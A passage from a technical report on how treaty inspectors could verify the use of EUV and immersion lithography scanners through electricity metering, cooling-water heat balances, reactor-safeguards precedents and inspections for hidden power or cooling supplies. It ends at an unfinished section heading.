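If the load varies by 3 per cent and the meter by 0.2 per cent, the total variation is 3.01 per cent. A much cheaper meter that varied by 1 per cent would raise the total to only 3.16 per cent. Inspectors looking for steps in the load would therefore gain almost nothing by moving from class 0.5S to class 0.2S.

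Meter accuracy matters more when the trace is missing. Suppose a fault wipes a month of readings but the meter's running total survives. A scanner left in sleep mode all month would have used about 365 megawatt-hours. The full 1,000-wafer run would add almost 10 per cent to that, which any meter would show. One 4.3-hour session would add about 0.5 per cent, and whether inspectors could detect it could depend on the meter's accuracy class. They would also need the sleep load to be as steady as the meter is accurate, so a class 0.2S meter is a sensible precaution but doesn't guarantee that they would detect the session.

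For immersion scanners, adding a second ordinary meter that serves only the laser would help far more than using one excellent meter. The laser might draw about two and a half times as much power during production as when idling. If its idle load also varies by 3 per cent, the step from idling to production is 50 standard deviations, compared with 9 for the whole machine in the middle case. The laser's step is still 50 standard deviations in the low case, because a smaller charger load comes with a smaller laser load.

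If an EUV scanner draws the same power idle as in production, a more precise meter on its total supply won't help inspectors tell the two apart. Any alarm level would catch the same share of idle minutes as production minutes, which is no better than chance. A class 0.1S meter taking a thousand readings a second would only record the same flat line in more detail. Meters on the motors that move the wafer and the mask might pick up a difference that the total doesn't show. Otherwise, inspectors could count every hour with the laser on as production. They would then only have to recognise the 400-kilowatt drop into sleep, and a class 0.5S meter is precise enough for that.

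## What does metering the cooling water add?

A cooling water meter is roughly ten times less accurate than a good electricity meter, but it can detect power that the electricity meter misses. If a host runs a scanner from a hidden cable or a battery, that energy still turns into heat, most of which warms the water. Metering each water loop separately might also show when an EUV scanner is making light even though its total power stays flat, but nobody seems to have tried this.

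### Measuring heat in water

The calculation is simple:

heat removed = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Mass flow is how many kilograms of water pass each second. Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree, about 4.18 kilojoules for water. To remove 1 megawatt with a 6-degree rise, a scanner needs

1,000 ÷ (4.18 × 6) ≈ 40 kilograms a second

or about 40 litres.

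The temperature rise is hard to measure accurately because it is small. An error of 0.1 degrees is 1.7 per cent of a 6-degree rise, or 17 kilowatts in this example, and 3.3 per cent of a 3-degree rise. Two ordinary industrial thermometers, each with an allowed error of 0.2 degrees, could give a difference that is wrong by 0.4 degrees. Heat meters therefore use paired sensors, which the maker matches so that most of their error cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other. Inspectors could also swap the two sensors between the pipes and average the results, which removes any constant offset.

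The European standard for heat meters, EN 1434, has three classes of flow sensor, with allowed errors of about 1, 2 and 3 per cent at the sensor's nominal flow. It adds separate limits, in per cent, for the other two parts of the meter:

sensor pair: 0.5 + 3 × (smallest rise ÷ actual rise)

calculator: 0.5 + (smallest rise ÷ actual rise)

The smallest rise is the lowest temperature difference the maker designed the meter to measure, often 3 degrees. At an actual rise of 6 degrees, the limits are 2 and 1 per cent. With a class 2 flow sensor, the whole meter could be wrong by up to 5 per cent, or more typically 3 per cent if the errors are unrelated. A meter designed for rises as small as 1 degree would cut the worst-case error to about 3.7 per cent.

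Flow is the other source of error. An ultrasonic meter sends sound diagonally across the pipe, with and against the current, and calculates the water's speed from the difference in travel time. A clamp-on meter fits on the outside, so nobody has to cut the pipe or stop the scanner. An in-line meter is a section of pipe with the sensors built in. *Uncertainties in the Anti-neutrino Production at Nuclear Reactors* (2008) describes an in-line design for power stations that sends sound along four separate paths, which helps when the water flows faster on one side of the pipe than on the other. The paper also mentions a different ultrasonic design that can reach an error of 0.25 per cent or better, though critics doubt that it does so in a working reactor. Clamp-on meters usually have errors of a few per cent, partly because the calculation depends on an accurate figure for the thickness of the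 pipe wall.

An in-line meter is probably worth installing for a treaty, since the host could fit it during planned maintenance. However, flow meters need a long, straight stretch of pipe, which may be hard to find under a crowded fab floor.

Inspectors have to record flow and temperature together. Suppose the water flows at 40 litres a second with a 6-degree rise half the time, and at 20 litres a second with a 3-degree rise the other half. It removes about 630 kilowatts of heat on average, but multiplying the average flow by the average rise gives only 560.

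### How quickly the heat shows up

Heat reaches the meter later than electricity does, because the machine itself has to warm up first. In the simplest model, the share of a step in power that shows in the water after time t is

1 − e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the heat capacity of the parts that warm up, divided by the flow times the specific heat of the water. If 10 tonnes of metal warm and cool with the water at 40 litres a second, τ is about 30 seconds. If all of an EUV scanner's roughly 180 tonnes did, it would be about nine minutes.

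A lot of 25 wafers takes about six and a half minutes, so the water would show almost all of the step in the first case and half of it in the second. Single wafers are much harder to see, because with a τ of 30 seconds, a ripple that repeats every 16 seconds shrinks to about a twelfth of its size. Inspectors who want to count wafers should therefore use the electricity meter.

### What reactor measurements achieve

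The best public evidence on accuracy comes from nuclear reactors, whose operators calculate power from the heat in the coolant. At a large power station the error can be below 1 per cent. The French utility EDF claimed 0.6 per cent for its reactors at Chooz, according to *Search for neutrino oscillations on a long base-line at the CHOOZ nuclear power station*. *Determining Reactor Neutrino Flux* (2011) attributes most of the uncertainty in such measurements to the flow rate.

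Operators at China's Daya Bay nuclear plant can't fit their most accurate type of flow meter in the primary loop, which cools the reactor core. *Improved Measurement of the Reactor Antineutrino Flux and Spectrum at Daya Bay* (2016) reports that they check the primary-loop measurement each month against a better one on the secondary loop, and adjust the primary measurement if the two differ by more than 0.1 per cent of full power. A fab could similarly use one good in-line meter on a main pipe to correct cheaper clamp-on meters on its branches.

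Research reactors are closer to a scanner in size, and their results are much worse. *Calibration of Thermal Power in the 3 MW TRIGA MARK II Research Reactor* (Hassan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on a reactor in Bangladesh. When the reactor's instruments showed 1 megawatt, the heat balance gave 831 kilowatts, 17 per cent less. At 2 megawatts it gave 12 per cent less. In the 1-megawatt test, the water cooled by only 1.8 degrees in the heat exchanger, so an error of 0.1 degrees would have changed the result substantially. The measurements on the two sides of the heat exchanger also differed, at 831 and 721 kilowatts, although nearly all the heat leaving one side should enter the other.

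Much of the missing heat may have gone into warming the reactor's pool. Hassan and colleagues took their readings after 20 minutes. By their figures, 100 kilowatts warms the pool by about 3.75 degrees an hour, so the 207 kilowatts missing at 1.5 megawatts would have warmed it by 2.6 degrees in that time. The pool was 2.7 degrees warmer than at the previous reading. This is a rough check, because the temperatures printed for the two higher powers don't reproduce the study's heat figures. Hassan and colleagues list stored heat as one of several possible causes. When they instead closed off the pool, ran the reactor at 100 kilowatts for an hour and calculated the heat from how fast the pool warmed, they got 98 kilowatts.

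When a heat balance disagrees with a reactor's instruments, either could be wrong. Al Anid (2025), in *The Thermal Power Calibration of the SLOWPOKE-2 SMR*, addressed this at a small reactor in Canada by lowering electric heaters of known power into its pool and comparing how fast the heaters and the reactor warmed the water. The reactor was producing 10 to 20 per cent more heat than its control room showed. A separate heat-balance calculation also gave a figure higher than the control room's reading, with uncertainties of 2 to 10 per cent.

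A scanner is easier to calibrate because nearly all its heat comes from electricity, which inspectors can already measure to within half a per cent. Each hour of steady operation is therefore much like one of Al Anid's heater tests.

### Checking the electricity against the heat

Nearly all of a scanner's energy ends up as heat, so over any steady period

electricity + other heat coming in = heat in the water + heat in the air and exhaust

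If the right-hand side is larger than the left by more than the measurement error, the scanner is probably receiving power that inspectors haven't metered.

Several flows of heat are hard to measure:

- **Room air.** Cabinets and panels warm the air around them. Removing 90 kilowatts with air that warms by 5 degrees takes about 15 cubic metres a second, spread over a large room, which is very hard to meter. Heat can also flow the other way. In two of the Bangladeshi tests the coolant pipes were colder than the room, so they absorbed heat from it.
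- **Hydrogen.** If the exhaust equipment burns an EUV scanner's hydrogen, every 100 litres a minute releases about 18 kilowatts. This heat doesn't come from electricity, so it looks exactly like hidden power. Inspectors would have to meter the hydrogen or leave the burner outside the metering boundary.
- **Pumping.** The fab's pumps push water through the scanner, and friction turns that work into heat. At 40 litres a second and a pressure drop of 3 bar, it adds 12 kilowatts.

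The next table gives an estimate of how well the balance could close for an EUV scanner drawing 900 kilowatts. All the sizes except that of the electricity are assumed, and so are all the errors except those of the two meters.

| Flow of energy | Size | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 900 kW | 3 kW |
| Heat in the water | 870 kW | 26 kW |
| Heat in the air and exhaust | 90 kW | 30 kW |
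| Burning hydrogen | 50 kW | 10 kW |
| Pumping | 12 kW | 4 kW |

If the errors are unrelated, they combine to about 41 kilowatts, or between 4 and 5 per cent of the electricity. A hidden 400-kilowatt supply for the drive laser would stand out clearly because it is almost ten times that error, but a hidden supply of 40 kilowatts would not.

Inspectors can detect smaller discrepancies by looking for changes. If a machine's water carries away 97 per cent as much energy as its electricity meter records, and that ratio has held for months, a jump to 105 per cent is suspicious even if nobody knows exactly how much heat goes into the air. Constant errors hardly matter in this comparison, so changes of 1 or 2 per cent might be detectable. But flow meters also drift. *Uncertainties in the Anti-neutrino Production at Nuclear Reactors* describes how deposits inside one common type make it read too high.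 On a scanner, this drift would look like a slow increase in hidden power.

Comparing the heat in the cooling water with the metered electricity is particularly useful if a host hides production by running the scanner from a battery behind the electricity meter, because the scanner releases heat when it uses the energy, not when the battery charges. During secret production on an immersion scanner, the water would carry away up to 27 kilowatts more heat than usual while the electricity meter showed no change. An increase of 9 kilowatts, the low estimate, would be harder to distinguish from ordinary variation.

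The host could respond by hiding the heat as well, with a tank of cold water or an unmetered pipe. It would then have to hide both the electricity use and the heat, and keep the two sets of meter readings consistent with each other.

### Can separate water loops show when the laser fires?

The hardest case for an electricity meter is an EUV scanner that draws the same power idle as in production. Metering the cooling water might help, because the heat could end up in different places even if the total stays the same.

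In production, the drive laser sends up to about 40 kilowatts of infrared light into the source vessel, the chamber where the light hits the tin. Nearly all of it becomes heat there. If the laser's amplifiers stay powered but no beam leaves, that energy warms the laser's own cooling water instead. No source seems to propose monitoring a scanner by tracking where this heat goes. The argument is inferred from how the machine works, and it depends on where the beam goes when the scanner needs no light.

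The table compares three possibilities with production, assuming that the laser draws the same electricity whether it is working or waiting.

| When the scanner needs no light | Heat in the laser's water | Heat in the source vessel's water |
|---|---|---|
| The laser's RF power is off | Falls by about 360 kW | Falls by up to 40 kW |
| RF power is on, but no beam leaves the laser | Rises by up to 40 kW | Falls by up to 40 kW |
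| The laser fires between the tin droplets | No change | Little change in total |

The third row is the method in the patent by Partlo and colleagues, and it is the least helpful for inspectors. A beam that misses the tin presumably ends in a water-cooled absorber beyond the point where the droplets pass. If the absorber shares its water with the rest of the vessel, the loop receives about the same heat whether or not the beam hits the tin. A meter on the absorber's own branch might still reveal the difference, because during production the plasma absorbs much of the beam and spreads its energy over the vessel walls and the collecting mirror.

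In the second row, the change should be easy to see if the vessel has its own cooling loop. The laser fires in bursts, so if it fires for 60 per cent of production time, the heat averages 24 kilowatts. At an assumed flow of 3 litres a second, that changes the water's temperature rise by almost 2 degrees. A meter on the combined water from the whole machine would not detect the change, because the same heat would only move from one pipe to another before the streams joined.

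Very little is public about how the cooling loops divide. The drive laser probably has separate connections, because *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (Shintake, 2024) refers to the laser's cooling-water flow, and ASML plans to change how the laser on its NXE:3800F uses low- and high-temperature water. A plumbing diagram from ASML would show how the loops divide.

Metering cooling water deeper inside the scanner might give more direct evidence. The NXE:3800E's source sends about 500 watts of EUV light into the scanner, and the first mirror absorbs about a third of it. If that mirror has its own cooling water flowing at, say, 1 litre a minute, steady light would warm the water by more than 2 degrees. Apart from any stray infrared, only EUV light reaching the mirror should cause that warming. But the sensor would have to sit in one of the most delicate parts of the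 machine, and the host and ASML would probably both object.

### When the machine or the water changes

Any ratio of heat to electricity that inspectors measure holds only until somebody changes the equipment. ASML's plan for warmer cooling water, for example, could change the ratio. The scanner would still put nearly the same heat into its water, because much of the expected 100-kilowatt saving would be at the fab's chillers. But in a 22-degree room, pipes at 18 degrees absorb heat from the air and pipes at 30 degrees give it off, so less of the scanner's heat would reach the meter after the change.

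Recovering hydrogen has a similar effect. If 80 per cent of it no longer burns, the heat from burning falls from 50 kilowatts to 10 in the example above. An inspector who didn't know about the new equipment might think the host had disconnected a hidden supply.

Other upgrades will add heat. The German technology site heise online reports that ASML has tested a 1,000-watt EUV source and wants it ready for mass production by 2030. The source would use twice as many tin droplets a second and hit each with three laser pulses instead of two. Unless the new laser is more efficient, both the laser and the source vessel will need more cooling. After each such change, inspectors would have to measure the machine again in production, idle and sleep modes.

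### How inspectors already do this at reactors

The closest precedent is the advanced thermohydraulic power monitor, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, uses at research reactors (IAEA, *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, 2011). It measures the temperature and, with ultrasonic sensors, the flow of the water in a reactor's primary cooling loop, then calculates the reactor's power and the total energy it has produced. Inspectors compare the results with what the operator declared.

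They care about energy because it limits how much plutonium a reactor can make. As a rule of thumb, some reactors make about a gram for each megawatt-day of heat. At that rate, a 25-megawatt reactor running all year would make around 9 kilograms, slightly more than the 8 that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. In *Safeguards at research reactors* (1996), Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm write that the agency makes extra checks for secret production at reactors above 25 megawatts. About 10 of the roughly 180 research reactors and similar facilities then under safeguards were above that level.

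The monitors serve nearly the same purposes as a scanner meter. Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm list power monitoring among the ways to confirm that a reactor is shut down or hasn't run long enough to matter. Reid, Budlong-Sylvester and Anzelon (2016), in *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards for Research Reactors*, also want inspectors to catch reactors that run above their rated power or for more hours a week than declared. They suggest checking how much heat the cooling system can remove, since a reactor with far more cooling than it needs could run at higher power than its operator declares. Inspectors could likewise check whether a scanner's cooling pipes are too large for its declared load.

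The IAEA owns the instruments and doesn't rely on the operator's. It tests each unattended system for at least 90 days before installing it, and keeps the computer in a cabinet that reveals tampering, with backup power for short outages. In *Verifying the Research*, the IAEA says that knowing how much plutonium a reactor has produced lets inspectors adjust how often they visit.

The method has clear weaknesses. Reid and colleagues report that the IAEA uses it at only a limited number of high-power reactors, with "some success", and that it needs more investment to become more capable and practical. *Reactor monitoring and safeguards using antineutrino detectors* (2008) calls the device "quite invasive" because it requires access to the primary cooling loop, though that paper promotes a rival technology. Inspectors rarely measure power at power reactors, according to *Nu Tools* (2021), because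 they can count the fuel instead. The IAEA doesn't seem to have published how accurate the monitors are.

A power monitor also can't show what a reactor is used for. Reid and colleagues worry about operators who put undeclared material into a reactor to turn it into plutonium. Operators could do this while running the reactor at its declared power. A host could likewise print undeclared chips during a scanner's declared hours.

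Reactor inspectors can also tolerate much larger errors than scanner inspectors can. A 5 per cent error in a year's heat from a 25-megawatt reactor corresponds to less than half a kilogram of plutonium, far below the 8 kilograms that matter. For an EUV scanner averaging 900 kilowatts, the same error is 394 megawatt-hours, enough to run the machine for almost 1,000 hours at 400 kilowatts above its sleep load. In that time, at 230 wafers an hour and twenty passes each, it could expose the EUV layers of more than 11,000 wafers. Scanner inspectors would therefore have to use the heat meter mainly to check the electricity trace hour by hour, and give the meter's annual total little weight.

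## Could a host hide a second power line or cooling pipe?

A host would struggle to hide a second supply for a whole EUV scanner from inspectors who can walk around the floor below it. A second supply for an immersion scanner would be easier to hide, because the extra power the scanner needs for production could come through a single industrial socket.

### Most of the connections are downstairs

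In a modern fab, the sub-fab is a service floor beneath the cleanroom, full of pumps, pipes and power supplies. It holds an EUV scanner's drive laser, pumps and exhaust equipment. In the layout shown in *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, 2019), the laser's amplifiers share a housing, supporting equipment is in separate cabinets, and a tube carries the infrared beam up to the source vessel. Engerran (2021) writes in *Understanding the integrated vacuum challenges of HVM EUV Lithography* that all this equipment may take up significantly more floor space than the scanner does in the cleanroom.

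No public source seems to give the number of electrical feeds on an EUV scanner. The layout suggests at least one each for the scanner body, the laser, its supporting cabinets, and the pumps and exhaust equipment. An immersion scanner probably has fewer, mainly for the scanner body, the excimer laser and some temperature-control cabinets.

### Where the boundary goes

A bypass is any supply that crosses the metering boundary without passing through a meter. If inspectors draw the boundary around the machine in the cleanroom, the drive laser is already outside it, so the host doesn't need to hide anything. Drawing the boundary around everything ASML includes in its own energy measurements would bring the laser inside.

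Energy can also cross the boundary as light. In principle, a second drive laser elsewhere in the sub-fab could send its beam up the tube. Only about 40 kilowatts would enter the source vessel, which is about the size of the heat balance's likely error. But the laser would still need a supply of at least 400 kilowatts, and it would be hard to miss because the newest model weighs more than 20 tons (Photonics Online, 2025). Inspectors could check for a second laser by following the tube down to its source.

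They also have to choose where on the supply to put the meters. The loads in this table are round numbers for illustration.

| Meter location | Load it measures | A 0.2% error | How a host could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's terminals | 1 MW | 2 kW | Connect another supply on the machine's side of the meter |
| Distribution panel | 2 MW | 4 kW | Feed the machine from a different panel, or put a battery between panel and machine |
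| Site substation | 100 MW | 200 kW | Generate power on site, or let the scanner's load disappear into the total |

Meters at the machine's terminals are the hardest to bypass, because every supply has to reach the machine, wherever it starts. But inspectors need a meter on every feed and access to a crowded sub-fab. A panel meter is easier to install, but the host could move a cable to another panel without touching the meter.

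Using both gives inspectors a further check. *Lightweight LSTM Model for Energy Theft Detection via Input Data Reduction* (2025) divides electricity theft into tampering with the meter and bypassing it, and uses an upstream "parent" meter to look for either. *Privacy-Preserving Electricity Theft Detection based on Blockchain* (2023) gives the test as a formula. In words, somebody is probably taking unmetered power if

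upstream reading > sum of downstream readings + cable losses + margin of error

If a panel supplies 1,400 kilowatts and the meters on its machines add up to 990, with 10 lost in the cables, about 400 kilowatts are going somewhere else. This comparison reveals a cable that branches off between the panel and the machine, but not a cable from a different panel unless inspectors meter that panel as well.

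### How big the hidden supply has to be

For a three-phase supply,

current = power ÷ (√3 × voltage × power factor)

The power factor allows for current that flows without delivering useful energy. At 400 volts and an assumed power factor of 0.95, 1 megawatt takes about 1,500 amperes. The width of a cooling pipe depends on how fast the water moves:

pipe width = √(4 × flow ÷ (π × speed))

Removing 1 megawatt of heat takes about 40 litres of water a second if the water warms by 6 degrees. At 2 metres a second, that flow needs a pipe about 16 centimetres wide, and a second one to carry the water back. The next table applies both formulas to four loads a host might want to hide. The 150 kilowatts used for one example machine is a round number, slightly above the estimate of 125 kilowatts for an immersion scanner.

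| Hidden load | Power | Current at 400 V | Cooling water | Pipe width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole EUV scanner | 1 MW | 1,500 A | 40 litres/s | 16 cm |
| EUV drive laser only | 400 to 670 kW | 600 to 1,000 A | 16 to 27 litres/s | 10 to 13 cm |
| Whole smaller machine | 150 kW | 230 A | 6 litres/s | 6 cm |
| Immersion scanner's extra load in production | 27 kW | 40 A | 1 litre/s | 3 cm |

Carrying 1,500 amperes takes roughly a dozen cables, each about as thick as a broom handle, or a set of solid copper bars called a busbar. It also takes a wardrobe-sized set of breakers and switches, called switchgear, to control the supply. The 150-kilowatt machine needs one cable about as thick as a wrist, and a 40-ampere supply needs one about 2 centimetres thick.

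A host could use a thinner cable to supply an EUV scanner by raising the voltage. At 11,000 volts, 1 megawatt takes only about 55 amperes, which one modest cable could carry across the site. But the host would then need a transformer weighing a few tonnes near the scanner, and heavy cables for the last few metres. Inspectors should therefore search most carefully close to the machine.

### Why the factory's total is too coarse

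A meter at the site substation covers every cable that draws on the grid supply, including any that inspectors haven't found, but it could miss an immersion scanner because of measurement error. An error of 0.2 per cent on a 100-megawatt fab is 200 kilowatts, which is more than an immersion scanner draws and half of what an EUV drive laser draws while waiting.

Inspectors can cancel out a steady meter error by comparing one hour with the next, but this doesn't remove changes in the fab's own electricity use. Tom's Hardware's *Each EUV chipmaking tool consumes as much power as a small city* puts EUV equipment at about 11 per cent of that use. The rest includes other machines, air conditioning and cooling. If a hot afternoon raised the fab's total use by 2 per cent, or 2 megawatts, the increase would be five times the drive laser's minimum.

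Electricity companies have the same problem with theft. *The Challenge of Non-Technical Loss Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* (Glauner, Meira and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of one detection method on 30 customers whose meters recorded use every half hour for six days. The method estimated how much electricity the cables should lose at a given temperature and treated any further loss as theft. It detected 22 per cent of cases when thieves took 1 per cent of the electricity, 78 per cent when they took 2 per cent, 98 per cent when they took 3 per cent, and all cases when they took 4 per cent or more.

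A hidden 400-kilowatt supply would be 0.4 per cent of a 100-megawatt fab's load, well below the smallest theft in that test. For it to reach 4 per cent, inspectors would have to run the balance on a part of the fab that uses no more than 10 megawatts. For an immersion scanner's extra 27 kilowatts, the limit is about 675 kilowatts, or the load of five such scanners. These limits are only a rough guide, because a fab isn't much like the test's 30 electricity customers.

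Glauner and colleagues explain that energy balances often fail in emerging economies because the network keeps changing, equipment breaks, and the power company would have to read all the meters at the same moment. Conditions in a fab should be better in some ways, because inspectors could easily synchronise their meters and the wiring probably changes less than a growing city's. But the inspectors would depend on the host for the wiring diagram, whereas a power company doesn't usually depend on electricity thieves for its network map.

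Results from real power grids are less encouraging. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Electricity-Theft Behavior via Multi-Source Data*, studied 310,786 customers in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, of whom investigators had caught 4,501 stealing electricity. Their software combined each customer's recorded use with the weather and unexplained losses in the area around the local transformer. When the State Grid of China used it to choose sites to visit in August 2019, 15 per cent of the suspects were stealing, about ten times the rate among all customers. Several earlier models had found no thieves. The software was therefore useful for deciding where to look, but most of the people it flagged were innocent.

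In one of their cases, the area's unexplained losses rose when the thief's recorded use fell, then became fairly stable after investigators caught him or her. Inspectors at a fab could similarly check whether unexplained power use rises when a scanner is supposedly in sleep mode. Twenty such rises of four hours each would be much stronger evidence than a small gap in the annual total.

Illegal Bitcoin mining in Malaysia shows that large loads can escape a utility's notice, at least for a while. DW reports that the national utility found 13,827 sites between 2020 and August 2025 and lost more than $1 billion. At an assumed price of 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the loss averages over 700 megawatt-hours per site, compared with about 1,100 megawatt-hours a year for an immersion scanner. The utility's response includes trial meters at distribution substations to find gaps between the power supplied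 and the power billed, according to The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss from illegal electricity use in cryptocurrency mining*.

According to The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025), the authorities use heat-sensing drones and handheld sensors to find bitcoin miners, who install heat shields and play birdsong to cover the noise. Drones would be much less useful over a fab, whose legitimate operations give off many megawatts of heat. But treaty inspectors already know which machine to watch, and its owner can't easily move it to another site.

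### Five ways to get around the meters

A full second power feed would let a host run a scanner that it had declared completely off. A transformer, switchgear and cables for 1 megawatt might cost a few hundred thousand dollars (a rough estimate), which is very little compared with the price of a high-NA EUV machine. eeNews Europe's *Power is next challenge for EUV lithography* gives a reported price of $350 million. The second feed would be hard to hide, because installing it takes a lot of copper and a team of electricians, and somebody inspecting the wiring should find it. If they missed it, measurements of the cooling water would still show a megawatt of heat leaving a machine that was declared off.

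A single wrist-thick cable would be enough to power an immersion scanner. A sub-fab contains many such cables, so inspectors would have to trace each one that reaches the machine.

A host that has declared its EUV scanner asleep could hide a feed for the drive laser alone. The hidden feed would supply the laser with 400 to 670 kilowatts, while the ordinary supply would keep powering the pumps and electronics through the meter, which would show a normal sleep load. This is cheaper than a full feed and needs fewer cables, and the laser has its own cabinets to connect them to. The metered load might still rise slightly when the stages begin to move.

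A laser in sleep mode should produce very little heat, so if the host ran it on a hidden power line, a meter on the laser's own cooling water would show this most clearly. A heat balance for the whole machine would also reveal it, so the host would have to hide a cooling pipe as well as the power line.

A host could power a scanner with a local generator or batteries. A generator would bypass the grid and any meter at the substation. Running an EUV laser at 400 kilowatts for the 87 hours needed to process 1,000 wafers would take 35 megawatt-hours, or roughly 9,000 litres of diesel. The fuel would cost about $10,000, and a suitable generator perhaps $100,000 or more. Many fabs already have emergency generators, so finding one would not prove that the host is secretly running a scanner. Inspectors would have to record how long each generator runs or check how much fuel it burns.

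A battery is quieter than a generator. One 4.3-hour session would take about 1.7 megawatt-hours, and a battery that size fits in a shipping container and might cost $350,000 at $200 per kilowatt-hour. The host could charge it slowly from another part of the fab. But neither a battery nor a generator shortens the last stretch of cable, which must carry 600 amperes to the laser, and the heat still ends up in the cooling water.

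An immersion scanner's extra load is small enough for a battery on wheels to supply. The host could roll the battery away between sessions, and only a socket would remain.

A host might add **separate cooling** to any of the hidden power supplies to keep the extra heat out of the heat balance. A chiller that removes 400 kilowatts of heat would need roughly 100 kilowatts of electricity and a pair of 10-centimetre pipes, and it would release about 500 kilowatts of heat outdoors. It might cost $100,000 to $200,000. Inspectors could look for the pipes, and for a cooling unit that runs when the machines it is declared to serve don't need it.

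A host could absorb the heat in a tank of cold water, so that no chiller has to run during the session. If the water warms by 10 degrees, an EUV laser's 4.3-hour session would need about 150 cubic metres, enough to fill a cube more than 5 metres high. An hour of an immersion scanner's extra load would need only 2.3 cubic metres. The host could also blow the immersion scanner's extra heat into the cleanroom, where inspectors probably could not measure it.

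If a host moved a scanner to an unmonitored building, the meters left behind would read zero, as they would if the machine were off. Inspectors therefore have to check that the machine is still there. Moving an EUV scanner means taking apart roughly 180 tonnes of equipment, rebuilding it and getting it to print accurately again, which would probably take months and cost millions of dollars. The new building would also have to suit the machine. Lab Design News' *Anchoring NY's $10B Plan* describes a cleanroom for a high-NA scanner with 22-foot ceilings, compared with an industry standard of 15 feet, and an overhead crane for installation and maintenance.

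Immersion scanners are smaller and fit in older buildings, but moving one would leave an obvious gap on the cleanroom floor. A camera or a visit every few weeks should be enough to notice the move.

### Checking the drawings against the building

Inspectors could begin with a list of every cable, pipe and duct that the machine needs, preferably from the manufacturer. ASML already prepares something like this. Its job advertisement *Factory Preparation Competence Engineer* describes a package for customers with installation manuals, utility data sheets and some technical drawings. ASML also audits a customer's preparations before a new type of system arrives. If inspectors found a 600-ampere cable to the laser that the data sheet didn't list, the host would have to explain it.

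Nuclear inspectors have done similar work for decades, called design information verification, in which they compare a facility with the design its operator declared. Reid and colleagues explain that the IAEA has to repeat this check whenever a research reactor changes in a way that matters for safeguards, including an increase in its capacity to remove heat. A treaty on scanners could likewise require a repeat inspection whenever an operator installs new chillers, pipes or electrical panels.

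Reid and colleagues report that states often give nuclear inspectors incomplete design information. Some left out hot cells, the shielded rooms where workers handle radioactive material, saying they didn't intend to process nuclear material there. A host could similarly leave out an electrical panel, claiming that it serves other machines. Inspectors discovered many past cases of misuse and diversion only long afterwards, though they generally had weaker access rights then than the IAEA's newer agreements provide. Inspectors at a fab would therefore need the right to open any cabinet near a scanner, whether or not the host had declared it.

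They would also face a lot of detail, much of it secret. *Design Information Verification for Nuclear Safeguards* lists large amounts of data, complex facilities and concerns about proprietary information among the practical problems, and a sub-fab would have all three.

Some of the IAEA's tools would help inspectors find a hidden line or pipe. *Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification*, by Jung, Lebrun and colleagues, describes a laser scanner that builds a three-dimensional model of a room in a few minutes, accurate to within millimetres. On a later visit, inspectors scan the room again and software highlights whatever has changed. A new busbar or 10-centimetre pipe should stand out. The laser can't reach behind other objects, so inspectors have to scan from several positions, and they could still miss one more cable at the bottom of a full tray.

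The same paper covers two tools for finding things behind surfaces. Ground-penetrating radar can find objects under a floor, reaching up to 15 metres into dry sand or concrete but sometimes less than 1 metre into wet clay. Infrared cameras can detect temperature differences as small as 0.1 degrees and can reveal pipes through walls. A pipe carrying water that leaves a machine 6 degrees warmer than it arrived should be easy to see if the pipe isn't well insulated.

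None of these tools would detect a host using a cable that was already in place. Large factories often have spare circuits, and connecting one to a different breaker changes almost nothing that a camera or laser scanner can record. The first inspection is therefore the most important. Inspectors would have to trace every cable from the machine back to its source, put a temporary current sensor around each one while the scanner runs, and remove or seal the spares.

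### Pulling the plug

A witnessed disconnection test is more direct. The scanner exposes test wafers, the host stops it safely, and inspectors watch as the host opens the breaker on each metered feed. They then check every cabinet for voltage and ask the host to restart the machine. If any part of it runs, it has another source of power.

Disconnection tests need some care, because fabs design their equipment to survive power failures. Backup batteries may keep the scanner's computers running. Engerran writes that an EUV vacuum system must keep working when a pump fails, so disconnecting one pump may have no effect on the scanner even if the host is hiding nothing. A better test would require that no light source can fire. With its feed disconnected, an EUV drive laser shouldn't be able to produce a beam, and an excimer laser shouldn't be able to produce more than the few pulses stored in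 its circuits.

A dishonest host can pass the test by leaving its hidden supply switched off that day. A successful test therefore shows that no other supply was live during the test, and that the declared breakers feed the equipment on the drawings. The host might still be able to connect another supply the next morning.

Surprise tests would be harder for a host to prepare for, but they are expensive. Singer's *EUV* quotes a manager at Edwards as saying that EUV machines are made for continuous operation, and cutting all power to one could lose the fab days of production. A reasonable compromise would be to disconnect everything during planned maintenance and only the drive laser on surprise visits.

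### Cameras and surprise visits

Cameras in the sub-fab could record somebody laying a cable or wheeling in a battery, but not somebody throwing a switch in another room. The host may also not want cameras near its other machines. The best place for them is probably around the scanner's terminals and pipe connections, because every hidden supply has to connect there and there is less to keep secret.

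Surprise visits are poor at catching short runs in progress. If a machine runs secretly for a fraction f of the year and inspectors make n visits at random times, the chance that at least one visit falls during a run is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

An EUV run of 87 hours takes up 1 per cent of the year, so monthly visits have about an 11 per cent chance of catching it. For the 194-hour immersion run in the earlier example, the chance is about 24 per cent. Raising the chance for the EUV run to 95 per cent would take about 300 visits a year. All these figures assume that inspectors reach the machine before the host can stop it.

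Visits are much better at finding equipment that stays in place. If a hidden cable stays in place all year and each visit has a 20 per cent chance of finding it (an invented figure), twelve visits have a 93 per cent chance. The host's best response is to use equipment it can remove. Removal is feasible for a 27-kilowatt battery but not for a dozen heavy cables.

Reid and colleagues suggest combining surprise visits with "mailbox" declarations, in which the operator enters its plans and daily records into a system that only the IAEA can access, so the operator can't change them later. A host would then have to declare a scanner idle before knowing whether inspectors were coming.

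### What a determined host could still do

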